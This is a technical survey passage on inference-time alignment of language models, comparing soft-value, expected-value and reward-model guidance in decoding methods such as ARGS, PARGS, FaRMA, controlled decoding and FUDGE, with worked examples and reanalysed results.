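Loose wording can obscure these differences. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) starts from the KL-regularized objective and describes the score in its token-level solution as the "expected future reward after taking action". This description doesn't specify which policy generates the remaining tokens or whether the score includes a KL penalty for them, the two details that distinguish three of the four scores.

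### When the scores nearly agree

The soft value always lies between the expected value and the unregularized optimal value. The lower bound follows from Jensen's inequality, because the exponential function is convex and so the average of exp(r/β) is at least the exponential of the average of r/β. The upper bound holds because an average cannot exceed its largest term. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the soft value as an interpolation between these two values, which approaches the expected value as β grows and the unregularized optimal value as β shrinks to zero.

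*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* gives the exact size of the lower gap:

V(s) − E_ref[r | s] = β KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) )

This is the shortfall identity from the previous section, applied to the reference model at a prefix s. The two distributions here are over completions of s.

For large β, a short expansion gives a more usable estimate. Let d be the difference between the reward and its mean. The average of exp(d/β) is approximately 1 + Var/(2β²), because the average of d is zero. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

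V(s) ≈ E_ref[r | s] + Var_ref(r | s) / (2β)

Lu draws a similar conclusion for diffusion models, where guidance by mean reward agrees with exact guidance only to first order in 1/β. In the restaurant example at β = 0.5, the estimate is 0.75 after "Quite" and 0.99 after "Very", while the exact values are 0.717 and 0.955.

Only differences between candidate tokens affect the choice, so expected-value guidance is nearly exact when the variance term is about the same for every plausible next token, even if that term is large. It is exact if the rewards after each token follow normal distributions with equal variances, because the expansion then has no terms beyond the variance. It is inaccurate when one token leads to a predictable reward and another leaves a small chance of a very high one.

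For a reward of 0 or 1, the expected value p is the probability of success, and it determines the soft value. Expected-value guidance still fails because it weights a token by exp(p/β) instead of the exact factor, 1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1). At β = 0.1, a token that raises the chance of success from 5% to 10% should get about twice the weight, and so should one that raises it from 50% to 100%. Expected-value guidance multiplies the weight by 1.65 in the first case and by 148 in the second. If the reward can take more than two values, the mean no longer determines the soft value, and the decoder needs information about the whole distribution of rewards.

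The gap between the soft value and the unregularized optimum depends on the probability q that the reference model generates the best completion. W(s) is at least q times the largest exponential, so the soft value is at most β log(1/q) below the maximum. This bound is small when q is one half, but it is 13.8β when q is one in a million. Long responses usually have tiny probabilities, so the unregularized value is a safe substitute for the soft value only when β is very small or many different completions have the top reward.

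### A tree with two branches

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference between expected value and soft value with a two-branch tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference model chooses each branch half the time.

Expected-value guidance compares 0.1 on the left with 0.05 on the right, so it favours the left branch at every β. Guidance by the unregularized optimal values compares 0.1 with 1, so it favours the right branch at every β. The soft value on the left is always 0.1, but on the right it is β log(0.05 exp(1/β) + 0.95), which is 0.082 at β = 1 and 0.70 at β = 0.1. The optimum therefore favours the right branch when β is below about 0.73 and the left branch when β is higher and penalizes drift more heavily. The other two scores don't depend on β, so they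 can't reproduce this switch.

The next table gives the probability of choosing the right branch and the resulting objective, which is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence over the whole response. The three guided rules behave identically within the right branch, because the next choice finishes the response and the true reward is available.

| Score used at the branch | Right, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.1 | Right, β = 1 | Objective, β = 1 |
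|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model throughout) | 50% | 0.075 | 50% | 0.075 |
| Expected value under the reference | 37.8% | 0.324 | 48.8% | 0.091 |
| Unregularized optimal value | 99.99% | 0.631 | 71.1% | −0.004 |
| Soft value | 99.8% | 0.631 | 49.6% | 0.091 |

At β = 0.1, expected-value guidance goes left about 62% of the time, while the optimum does so only 0.2% of the time. The unguided reference model has a 5% chance of success on the right branch, but a guided decoder that enters that branch at this β reaches the reward of 1 more than 99.9% of the time, with a KL penalty of about 0.3 in units of reward. Because expected-value guidance ignores the effect of later guidance, it loses nearly half of the attainable objective.

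At β = 1, the expected value works almost as well as the soft value, but the unregularized value works poorly. Guidance by the unregularized value sends 71% of responses to the right branch, compared with 49.6% under the optimum. Reliably reaching the reward of 1 on that branch would require a KL divergence of about 3 nats, and the penalty for that at this β is far larger than the reward. The decoder therefore mostly enters the branch and does not get the reward, and its objective is lower than that of the unguided reference model. The variance estimate of the soft value on the right branch is 0.074 at β = 1, close to the exact 0.082. At β = 0.1 the estimate is 0.29, far below the exact 0.70, because higher-order terms in the expansion dominate when a rare outcome has a large exponential weight.

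Zhou and colleagues prove two theorems about the limit as β goes to zero, with general probabilities p_L and p_R for the two branches. By Theorem 4.1, which concerns reward, expected-value guidance always chooses the left branch in this limit, for a reward of 0.1, while the optimum always chooses the right branch and the path with reward 1. Lowering the penalty on drift therefore does not fix expected-value guidance. Its reward is 0.44 at β = 0.1 and falls towards 0.1 as β shrinks further.

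According to Theorem 4.2, the KL divergence of expected-value guidance tends to log(1/p_L) and that of the optimum to log(1/p_R), so expected-value guidance drifts further if the left branch is much rarer than the right. These limits cover only the choice of branch. On the right, the optimum must also pick a continuation with reference probability 0.05, which adds log 20, or about 3.00 nats. Over the whole response, expected-value guidance has the higher limit only if the right branch is more than 20 times as likely as the left. If the two branches are equally likely, its limit is 0.69 nats and the optimum's is 3.69.

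The paper concludes from the two theorems that expected-value guidance has both lower reward and higher KL divergence than the optimum on this tree. With equal branches and the same small β, its reward is lower but its divergence is not higher. A fairer test compares the methods at equal divergence, where the optimum has a higher expected reward. Expected-value guidance at β = 0.1 has an expected reward of 0.44 at 1.16 nats. The optimum for a β of about 0.26 has the same divergence and an expected reward of 0.53. In the limit, expected-value guidance has an expected reward of 0.1 at 0.69 nats, which is worse on both counts than the optimum for β = 1, with 0.112 at 0.02 nats.

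## Scoring unfinished text with a reward model: ARGS

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) proposed ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, so that developers could switch to a new reward model without repeating PPO training. ARGS scores unfinished text with an ordinary reward model, whose output is the most readily available of the four candidate scores.

### One decoding step

At each step the language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the decoder keeps the k most probable ones. It appends each candidate a to the prefix s, runs the reward model on the extended prefix, and computes

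score(a) = LM(a|s) + w × r(sa)

Here LM(a|s) is the language model's output for the token and w sets the strength of the guidance. ARGS-greedy adds the highest-scoring candidate. ARGS-stochastic samples a candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). The decoder repeats this with the longer prefix until the response ends or reaches a length limit.

Each new token requires one pass through the language model and k passes through the reward model. Both networks can reuse stored calculations for earlier tokens, so the extra computation depends mainly on k and the size of the reward model. With k = 10, Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding on OPT-2.7b, a Meta model from 2022. Their OPT reward models had at most 350 million parameters. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* estimates that ten calls to a reward model of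 similar size add 4.3 times the language model's own computation when that model is GPT-2-large, but only 0.47 times when it is the much larger Llama-2-7b.

### Conditions for exactness

Sampling at τ = 1 follows the exact next-token rule with w = 1/β if LM(a|s) is the token's log-probability, r(sa) equals the soft value V(sa), and every token is a candidate. Raw token scores can replace the log-probabilities, because at each step the two differ by a constant that cancels. Khanov and colleagues used w = 1.5 for their main results, which corresponds to a β of about 0.67.

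The stochastic version of ARGS used τ = 0.7, which raises the reference probabilities to the power 1.43 and increases the effective weight on the reward from 1.5 to 2.14. With k = 10, any token outside the ten most probable gets zero probability, however good the responses it leads to. The soft value also changes with β, so a fixed set of prefix scores can't be exact at every w.

Greedy selection departs from the optimum even when the scores are perfect. In the restaurant model with β = 0.5 and exact soft values, the tilted optimum writes "Very good" 51% of the time, but greedy selection always writes it. Greedy selection therefore has an expected reward of 1 and a KL divergence of −log 0.36, or 1.02 nats, so its objective is 1 − 0.5 × 1.02 = 0.49. The optimum scores 0.83. The unguided reference model scores 0.66, so greedy guidance does worse on the KL-regularized objective than no guidance,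 even though it raises the expected reward.

### Results against unguided decoding

Khanov and colleagues ran their main test on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of paired responses that crowd workers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, then trained a reward model that picked the preferred response in 74.58% of validation pairs. The next table gives the average reward on test prompts and a diversity score that falls when a response repeats itself. The last column gives the results of using OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare ARGS-greedy with each unguided method on 300 prompts.

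| Decoding method | Average reward | Diversity | ARGS-greedy wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.73 | 0.619 | 64.33% |
| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.783 | 54.33% |
| Top-p sampling | 5.12 | 0.813 | 55.33% |
| ARGS-greedy | 6.87 | 0.670 | – |
| ARGS-stochastic | 6.56 | 0.772 | – |

The paper reports a gain of 19.56% over greedy decoding, although these averages imply 19.9%. Neither percentage means much, because adding a constant to every reward would change it. The difference of 1.14 points is easier to interpret. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses differ by that much, people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 76% of the time.

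GPT-4 judged ARGS less favourably than that, even with ties counted as wins for ARGS. One likely reason is that the same reward model guided and scored the text, so the average reward includes any of that model's errors that the decoder exploited. The evidence that ARGS beats top-k sampling is weak. Top-k sampling won 45.67% of those comparisons, so ARGS won more often only if fewer than about 9% were ties.

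ARGS-stochastic produced more varied text than the greedy version, but its reward was 0.31 points lower. It outscored top-k sampling, the closest unguided equivalent, by 1.08 points, nearly as much as the greedy version outscored greedy decoding.

Raising the number of candidates from 10 to 40 made little difference. Raising w increased the average reward up to a point, then lowered it. The fall suggests that the prefix scores are poor forecasts of the final reward, because with exact soft values and sampling, a larger w can never lower the expected reward. Khanov and colleagues similarly suggest that a high w may favour short-term rewards. Exploitation of the reward model's errors can't explain the fall, because the average reward was computed with that same model.

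One of their sample responses looks like this kind of failure. Asked about winter gloves, the model under ARGS-greedy recommends leather and then writes seven sentences that begin "They are also". Each sentence names another good quality of the gloves, which may well raise the score of the text so far, but the repetition makes the whole answer worse.

The paper does not report KL divergence, so we cannot place its results on a reward–KL curve. It reports the similarity between prompt and response as a rough measure of coherence. This similarity fell slightly, from 0.544 with greedy decoding to 0.526 with ARGS-greedy, and fell further at large w.

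### What training leaves undetermined

The main objection to ARGS is that training the reward model on finished responses leaves prefix scores unconstrained. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* argues this by dividing a response's reward into one increment per token. The Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the sum of the increments, so a response of 100 tokens gives one equation with 100 unknowns, and infinitely many sets of prefix scores fit the training data equally well.

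In the paper's example, a reward model gives zero to every unfinished text and the correct reward to every finished one. Its training loss is the same as that of any other model that gives finished texts the same scores. But in ARGS it would affect only the choice to end the response, leaving the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged.

Even a uniform error in the prefix scores can change when a response ends. If the reward model scores all unfinished text two points too low, the error cancels between candidates that continue the response, but not between those candidates and stopping. At w = 1.5 and τ = 1, the error multiplies the odds of stopping by about 20 at every step.

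The theorem shows only that prefix scores may be arbitrary, so a particular network's scores could still be informative. A network uses the same weights for finished and unfinished text, so some of what it learns about finished text can carry over to unfinished text. The gains on HH-RLHF suggest that this happens, since we would not expect uninformative prefix scores to raise the reward by more than a point.

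The paper also compared a reward model with human judgement. Two people chose the more promising summary in each of 40 pairs, some of which were cut short. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of pairs cut at a quarter, half and three quarters of their length, where random guessing would give 50%. These figures are only suggestive, because there were about ten pairs at each length and ties were removed.

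### Training on partial responses

The remedy in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* is PARGS, which trains the reward model on prefixes as well. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, it cuts both after i tokens and minimises

−log σ( r(first i tokens of y_c) − r(first i tokens of y_r) )

over many values of i. Decoding then works as in ARGS, usually with sampling instead of greedy selection.

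PARGS assumes that the better of two responses also has the better prefix. People rarely label prefixes, so PARGS copies the label from the full response. The paper concludes that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores gives the log-odds that a response starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second.

A single score per prefix cannot always express those odds. Suppose prefix A always leads to reward 0, B always leads to 2, and C leads to a very high or very low reward with equal probability. C beats A half the time and B about half the time, so C needs the same score as each of them. A and B would then have equal scores, even though B beats A 88% of the time.

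*Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026) tested the assumption on summaries. Rashid cut the rejected summary at 25% or 50% of its length and had the reference model complete it three times. The chosen summary scored higher than the completions in 62% of cases with the 25% cut and 60% with the 50% cut, which he considers reasonable support. But the test compares a complete chosen summary with new endings for a rejected one, so it does not isolate the quality of the opening. Keeping more of the rejected summary should also have made the completions worse, but that rate hardly changed.

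PARGS gives prefixes a trained score, but it still misses the tilted optimum. For each length i, the partial-sequence reward defines a separate RLHF problem, in which the text ends after i tokens. Its solution is

π_i(s) ∝ π_ref(s) exp(r(s)/β)

for prefixes s of that length. The paper proves that the probability PARGS gives to token a after s is proportional to π_i(sa)/π_{i−1}(s). The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so PARGS in effect chooses each token as if the reward model would score the text immediately afterwards.

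The soft Bellman recursion relates the score of each prefix to the scores of its extensions. The PARGS loss does not enforce this relation because it only compares prefixes of equal length. The paper presents the ratio as a necessary compromise because exact token probabilities are intractable, but that intractability does not rule out estimating the soft value from samples.

PARGS did clearly better than ARGS on one of the paper's three main tasks, summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-2-large. The average reward over 100 samples was −0.11 for unguided sampling, 0.32 for controlled decoding, 1.57 for ARGS and 2.36 for PARGS. The greedy version of PARGS reached 2.06, so sampling does not account for all of the gain over ARGS. On HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7b, ARGS scored −0.97 and PARGS −0.88, which is well within sampling noise (p = 0.46). On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, ARGS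 scored 0.01 and PARGS 0.21 with Zephyr-7B (p = 0.04).

GPT-4 chose PARGS over ARGS in 73% of the Reddit comparisons. On UltraFeedback, it chose PARGS in 42% and ARGS in 35%, and rated 23% as ties.

### Scoring every candidate in one call

PARGS still needs k reward-model calls per token. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced FaRMA, which needs only one, regardless of k. Its reward model has the same architecture as a language model, and it reads the prefix once and outputs a score for every possible next token. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin et al. (2025) simplified the reward model of an earlier method, reward-augmented decoding. Their model also needs only one call per token, and it matched the original's performance at reducing toxicity and controlling sentiment.

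FaRMA also changes what the prefix score represents. Training alternates between the usual Bradley-Terry loss on finished responses and a second loss on prefixes of the chosen responses:

½ [ V(s) − max_a V(sa) ]²

This loss is zero when a prefix has the same score as its best one-token extension. If that holds at every step up to the end of the response, the score of a prefix is the highest reward among all its completions. FaRMA is therefore trained toward the unregularized optimal value. The second loss is practical only because one call to the network scores every token in the vocabulary. But most of those tokens never follow the prefix in the training data, so the maximum can fall on an extension whose score is too high, and the error then carries over to the prefix's score.

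Rashid and colleagues justify this target with two counterexamples. The one against PARGS uses three comparisons. The best response beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats two poor responses that open with the same words as the best. This shared opening loses to the mediocre response's opening twice and wins once, so PARGS gives it the lower score, although it leads to the best response.

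The other example is aimed at controlled decoding, which scores a prefix by its expected reward under the reference model. Suppose one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Controlled decoding ranks the second prefix higher because the expected rewards are 0 and 4. FaRMA ranks the first higher because it compares the highest reward each prefix can lead to, which is 6 for the first and 4 for the second.

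As in the two-branch tree, the correct ranking depends on β. FaRMA gives the correct ranking when β is below about 2.96, and controlled decoding gives it when β is higher. Rashid and colleagues argue that a value function should not depend on the reference model, which is right only if there is no penalty for drifting from that model. Developers could reuse such a score with another language model, but it can't be exact for both, because the soft value depends on the reference model.

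### Reward and speed compared

Rashid and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks, using Llama-3.2-1B for Reddit summaries, Pythia-2.8B for HH-RLHF and Zephyr-7B for UltraFeedback. A separate reward model, trained on full responses, scored the output. The comparison includes CARDS, a 2024 method that samples text one segment at a time and keeps a segment if its reward is high enough. Each cell gives the average reward and the total generation time in minutes, for 100 summaries or 50 responses on the other tasks.

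| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.98 (2 min) | 1.18 (2 min) | −1.62 (5 min) |
| ARGS | 1.46 (32 min) | 1.41 (26 min) | −1.35 (48 min) |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 (29 min) | 1.24 (27 min) | – |
| PARGS | 1.56 (31 min) | 1.63 (31 min) | −1.01 (50 min) |
| CARDS | 1.73 (17 min) | 1.92 (20 min) | – |
| FaRMA | 2.05 (5 min) | 1.80 (5 min) | −1.20 (11 min) |

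FaRMA was consistently much faster than ARGS. For Reddit summaries, ARGS took 16 times as long as unguided decoding, compared with the 1.9 times that Khanov and colleagues measured, because the reward model was now as large as the language model. ARGS needed about 657 model calls per summary, while FaRMA needed 107. On HH-RLHF, decoding with a 400-million-parameter FaRMA reward model took about as long as unguided decoding and still raised the average reward from 1.18 to 1.49.

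The differences in reward are less certain. The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.19 on the first two tasks and between 0.21 and 0.31 on UltraFeedback. FaRMA's lead over ARGS on Reddit summaries is much larger than these errors, but its lead over PARGS on HH-RLHF is not. PARGS scored higher than FaRMA on UltraFeedback, but the 2025 paper describes FaRMA as best on that task. Rashid corrects this in his 2026 thesis.

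These comparisons also omit KL divergence, so a method may have gained reward only by drifting further from the reference model. A high reward also does not guarantee a sound answer. For example, when asked how to be morally good, the model using FaRMA recommended "The Ethics of Autonomy" and attributed it to John Rawls, who did not write a book with that title.

Rashid also tested FaRMA on math problems, which can be scored without a reward model. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, FaRMA raised accuracy from 43% to 69% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 29% to 43% on the harder MATH-500. He did not run ARGS or PARGS on these problems.

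*Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026), a later comparison on grammar correction, also favours FaRMA. With a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average reward was 3.02 without guidance, 2.98 with ARGS, 2.96 with PARGS and 3.53 with FaRMA. Neither ARGS nor PARGS improved on unguided decoding, even in reward. FaRMA's advantage was statistically significant over the unguided model (p = 0.030) and ARGS (p = 0.038), but not quite over PARGS (p = 0.054).

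## Guiding with the expected reward: controlled decoding

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trained a classifier to read unfinished text and predict a property of the finished text. Controlled decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, applies the same idea to numerical rewards. It chooses each token using the expected reward under the reference model, so it can fail in the same way that score did on the two-branch tree. FUDGE avoids this problem because its task is narrower.

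### Predicting an attribute of the finished text

FUDGE generates text with a chosen attribute, such as a formal style. Bayes' rule gives the next-token probabilities:

π(a | s, attribute) ∝ π_ref(a|s) × P(attribute | sa)

The last factor is the probability that the text will have the attribute once the reference model finishes it. To estimate this, Yang and Klein train a classifier on labeled texts to predict the label of the whole text from each of its prefixes. The decoder multiplies the reference probability of each of the 200 most probable tokens by the classifier's output for that token, then rescales the results.

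Suppose the desired attribute in the restaurant example is that the response ends in "good". This has probability 0.5 after "Quite" and 0.9 after "Very", so the rule raises the probability of "Very" from 0.4 to 0.545, and the next word is then always "good". This gives the reference model with the "bad" responses removed, which is the small-β limit of the tilted optimum for a reward of 0 or 1. FUDGE therefore samples exactly from its target when the classifier is perfect and the candidates are not limited.

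The classifier suits this purpose only if it predicts how the reference model would finish the text. For their poetry test, Yang and Klein trained on 10 million samples from GPT2-Medium, the reference model. For formal translation, they trained on a separate dataset of formal and informal English, which contained none of the translation model's own completions.

In the poetry test, the decoder had to complete 154 couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that scans, rhymes and ends a sentence. GPT2-Medium never succeeded by itself. A fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time and FUDGE 44%, though FUDGE's lines were somewhat less grammatical. One completion had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, FUDGE wrote "pretty clear" rather than just "clear", which put the rhyme in the right place.

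A second test compared FUDGE, which uses this kind of forecasting, with a rule that only raises the scores of words on a given topic. Human judges found 75% of FUDGE's texts on topic, against 49% of the simple rule's. They rated fluency at 4.21 out of 5 for FUDGE and 2.50 for the simple rule, which often repeated the same words.

### The problem controlled decoding solves

Mudgal and colleagues replace the chance of an attribute with the expected value under the reference, V_ref(s) = E_ref[r(x,y) | s]. At each prefix they set a separate problem:

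maximise over π(·|s): E_{a∼π}[V_ref(sa)] − V_ref(s) − β KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

The first two terms together are the advantage, the gain in expected reward from choosing this token with π if the reference model writes everything after it. The paper's Theorem 2.1 gives the unique solution:

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(V_ref(sa)/β)

The proof uses the same algebra as the derivation of the tilted optimum, with tokens in place of responses and V_ref in place of the reward. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that guidance stops after the next token, which is true only at the last step. The paper's abstract describes the method as "provably sampling from a solution to the RL objective", but that objective is the more restrictive per-token one, not the whole-response objective behind RLHF and DPO.

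In the restaurant model, the two objectives rank controlled decoding and the tilted optimum differently. At β = 0.5, controlled decoding writes "Very" with probability 0.597, compared with 0.518 for the optimum. For the first word, controlled decoding scores higher on expected value minus β times that word's KL divergence, 0.699 to 0.693. Over the whole response, the optimum scores higher, 0.826 to 0.820.

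Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, explain the restriction by rewriting both problems as constraints. The whole-response version seeks the policy closest to the reference model among those with an expected reward of at least c, so good results after some prefixes can offset poor results after others. The per-token version requires the average of V_ref over the next token to reach c at every prefix. They prove that the per-token constraint implies the whole-response one, so it is stricter. Solving the per-token version exactly also requires a different guidance strength at each prefix, falling to zero wherever the reference model already reaches c, whereas controlled decoding uses one strength throughout.

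The choice of average matters for Mudgal and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness reward, which is the logarithm of a classifier's probability. At β = 1, the exact rule would weight each token by the average of that probability over the reference model's completions, which is the kind of quantity FUDGE estimates. Controlled decoding averages the logarithms instead. Suppose one token leads to responses that the classifier rates at 0.9 or 0.01 with equal probability, and another always leads to responses rated 0.3. The exact rule gives the first token 1.5 times the weight of the second, because its average is 0.455. Controlled decoding gives the second token 3.2 times the weight of the first, because the 0.01 rating dominates the average of the logarithms.

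### Two ways to train the prefix scorer

Controlled decoding needs a network, the prefix scorer, that estimates V_ref. The first training method, CD-FUDGE, samples responses from the reference model, scores each finished response and regresses every prefix on that final reward:

½ Σ_t [ V(s_t) − r(x,y) ]²

The reward of a single response is a noisy target, because the same prefix could have led to a different reward. But the mean is the prediction with the lowest average squared error, so the noise averages out given enough samples. After "Quite", the restaurant model's responses get rewards of 0 and 1 equally often, so a prediction of 0.5 minimizes the loss. Mudgal and colleagues prove that training on these single rewards gives, on average, the same gradient as training on the true expected values.

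The second method, CD-Q, uses the reward as the target only at the end of a response. Elsewhere, the target is the scorer's own average prediction one token later:

target(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) V(sa)

Training treats this target as fixed and moves V(s) towards it, so information about the reward spreads backwards from the final token. The target comes from the ordinary Bellman equation for the reference model. CD-Q averages over next tokens and so learns the expected value, while FaRMA takes the maximum and so learns the unregularized optimal value. The average is also less sensitive to errors on rare tokens, because the reference model gives those tokens little weight.

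CD-Q can learn from existing responses generated by another model, whereas CD-FUDGE needs fresh samples from the reference model to estimate the expected reward under that model. However, CD-Q needs the reference model's next-token probabilities throughout training, and it computes its targets from its own predictions, so errors in those predictions carry over into the targets.

### Choosing tokens or blocks

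The decoder can use the scorer token by token, as in Theorem 2.1, or in blocks. In the blockwise version, it samples K continuations of M tokens each from the reference model, keeps the one whose extended prefix has the highest score, and repeats until the response ends. If a block is long enough to hold the whole response, this becomes best-of-K with the scorer in place of the reward model. Shorter blocks let a user see the first words sooner, because the decoder can choose a block once each continuation has M tokens.

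Blockwise selection solves neither the per-token problem nor the whole-response one. It depends only on how the candidates rank, so some errors that matter in token-by-token guidance do not affect it. For example, when the reward is 0 or 1, the expected value and the soft value rank prefixes identically, so choosing the best block by either gives the same result. The rankings can differ for other rewards.

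Each selection adds at most log K − (K − 1)/K nats of KL divergence. With K = 4 this is 0.64 nats, so a response of 128 tokens adds up to 2.5 nats with blocks of 32 tokens and up to 10.2 nats with blocks of 8. Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks gave a worse tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness. But they plotted this upper bound instead of the measured divergence, and the bound is loosest when several of the K samples are identical, as often happens with short blocks. Some of the apparent disadvantage of short blocks may therefore come from using the bound.

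### Tests of the prefix scorer

The correct prefix score for a finished response is the reward itself, so a good prefix scorer should judge finished responses as well as the reward model does. Mudgal and colleagues tested this on 1,500 pairs from the HH-RLHF test set. The reward model agreed with the human label on 70.9% of pairs, CD-FUDGE on 62.9% and CD-Q on 63.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so the scorers lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing, even though prediction should be easiest on finished responses. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to noisy training data and call good performance on this test necessary but not sufficient.

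The two training methods differed more when the reward was the logarithm of the response's length. CD-Q's predictions closely followed the actual lengths of test responses, while CD-FUDGE's were much noisier. Blockwise CD-FUDGE also did worse than blockwise CD-Q on this task, and the authors suspect this was because of the noise. This is plausible, because taking the highest of K noisy scores favours blocks that the scorer overrates. On helpfulness and harmlessness, however, both blockwise versions improved substantially on the unguided model.

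Another experiment combined a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness with a reward for length. Guidance with the first reward alone made responses longer. Adding a negative weight on length during decoding kept responses near their original length but lowered the win rate, which suggests that length accounted for part of the original gain. Changing the balance between the two rewards required no retraining.

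The expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their expected values, so separate scorers can be combined exactly. Soft values add up this way only in special cases, such as when the rewards are independent given the prefix. Yang and Klein needed the same independence assumption to combine their classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings. An expected value also does not depend on β, so one scorer works at every guidance strength.

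The scorer depends on the reference model. Mudgal and colleagues tested how much this matters by using a scorer trained for PaLM 2-XXS with two larger models, PaLM 2-S for length and PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness. In both cases, CD-Q performed about as well as best-of-K on the new model. All three models belong to one family, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to a model that writes very differently.

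### Value Augmented Sampling

*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) presents a method closely related to controlled decoding. It also estimates the expected value under the reference and adds it, suitably scaled, to the frozen model's log-probabilities. The paper derives this rule one timestep at a time, with a multiplier that can vary between prefixes, so the per-token problem it solves differs from the whole-response problem, as in controlled decoding.

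The training target comes from TD(λ), a standard reinforcement learning method that blends the final reward with the network's predictions at later prefixes. Here λ sets the blend and is unrelated to the strength of guidance. The target ranges from the final reward alone, as in CD-FUDGE, to the network's prediction one token later. The latter is similar to CD-Q, but CD-Q averages over every possible next token. The final reward is noisy, and the network's predictions are inaccurate early in training, so intermediate settings balance these two problems.

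During decoding, the method evaluates only the k most probable tokens and gives all the others a mean value. Unlike in ARGS, any token can still be chosen. Han and colleagues also combine several rewards during generation. They tested the method on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose weights they could not access, by guiding its use of software tools.

### Guiding only some of the tokens

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) applies guidance only where the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution exceeds a threshold, instead of relying on an imperfect value estimate at every token. This is a sensible way to save computation, since guidance of moderate strength barely affects a confident choice. If the reference model gives one token probability 0.99, the probability of an alternative whose value is higher by β rises only from 0.01 to 0.027.

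The paper first proposes training the scorer with a different loss, which requires only that the average score along a response match the response's reward. It argues that CD-FUDGE's loss forces the score of every prefix towards the same reward, and reports that scorers trained with that loss gave nearly uniform values along a response. It then guides every token of two small models and scores the results with a separate reward model, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 general instructions.

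| Model and prompts | Unguided | ARGS | Regression at every prefix | Matching the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful prompts | −6.5 | −3.5 | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 1.8 | −9.6 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful prompts | −21.2 | −17.3 | −6.4 | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | −18.0 | −18.1 | −12.4 | −8.5 |

Both trained scorers did far better than ARGS, and matching the average did best throughout. The explanation for its lead is less convincing. Regression at every prefix does estimate the expected value if the responses come from the reference model, but the training responses in this comparison came from existing datasets, so that guarantee does not apply. The average-matching loss does not determine individual scores, because raising one prefix's score and lowering another's by the same amount leaves the average unchanged. Useful distinctions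 between prefixes must therefore come from how the network generalizes, as they do with the ordinary reward model in ARGS.

Entropy worked better than random choice, position in the response, or an attention-based measure for choosing which tokens to guide. For nearly all the models tested, reward peaked when the decoder guided between 20% and 80% of tokens, and guiding more sometimes lowered it. The best entropy threshold was usually near 1.0. The reference model was less certain on harmful prompts, so the same threshold selected more tokens there.

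With exact soft values, leaving some tokens unguided could never improve the KL-regularized objective, so a fall in reward under full guidance points to errors in the scores. The paper's other results are consistent with this explanation. When every token was guided, a stronger weight on the value sometimes made responses worse, while guiding only selected tokens worked with stronger weights. Guiding about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 in most settings, with roughly a quarter of the computation. The paper acknowledges that a high-entropy token can be unimportant and that a low-entropy one can have large effects later.

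The entropy of the reference model shows where guidance could change the text, but not whether the guidance is good. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) examines the guide's uncertainty instead, in a setting where a small specialist model steers a stronger general one. The specialist's entropy stayed near ln 2, the maximum for a choice between two options, in every domain tested and throughout the response, so its guidance was close to random at most steps. The paper's method, TUSA, intervenes only when the specialist is confident and the intervention is necessary.

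### Filtering tokens by value

Einbinder and colleagues keep the expected value but replace exponential reweighting with a threshold. Their reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, so V_ref(s) is the probability that the reference model will finish the prefix safely. The decoder draws candidate tokens from the reference model and accepts the first one that gives the extended prefix a value of at least c. If none of K candidates passes, it takes the one with the highest value. Except in this fallback, tokens that meet the threshold keep their relative probabilities and all others get probability zero.

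With exact values, this filter has two guarantees. It never makes the expected safety of a response lower than the reference model's. It also limits how often it disturbs responses that would have been safe anyway. If p is the reference model's probability of a safe response to a prompt, the share of safe responses that ever fall below the threshold is at most

[c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p]

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the limit is 11%. The proof uses the fact that, among responses that end safely, the odds of an unsafe ending change from token to token like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler's money rarely reaches a large multiple of the starting stake, so these odds rarely become high in a response that ends safely.

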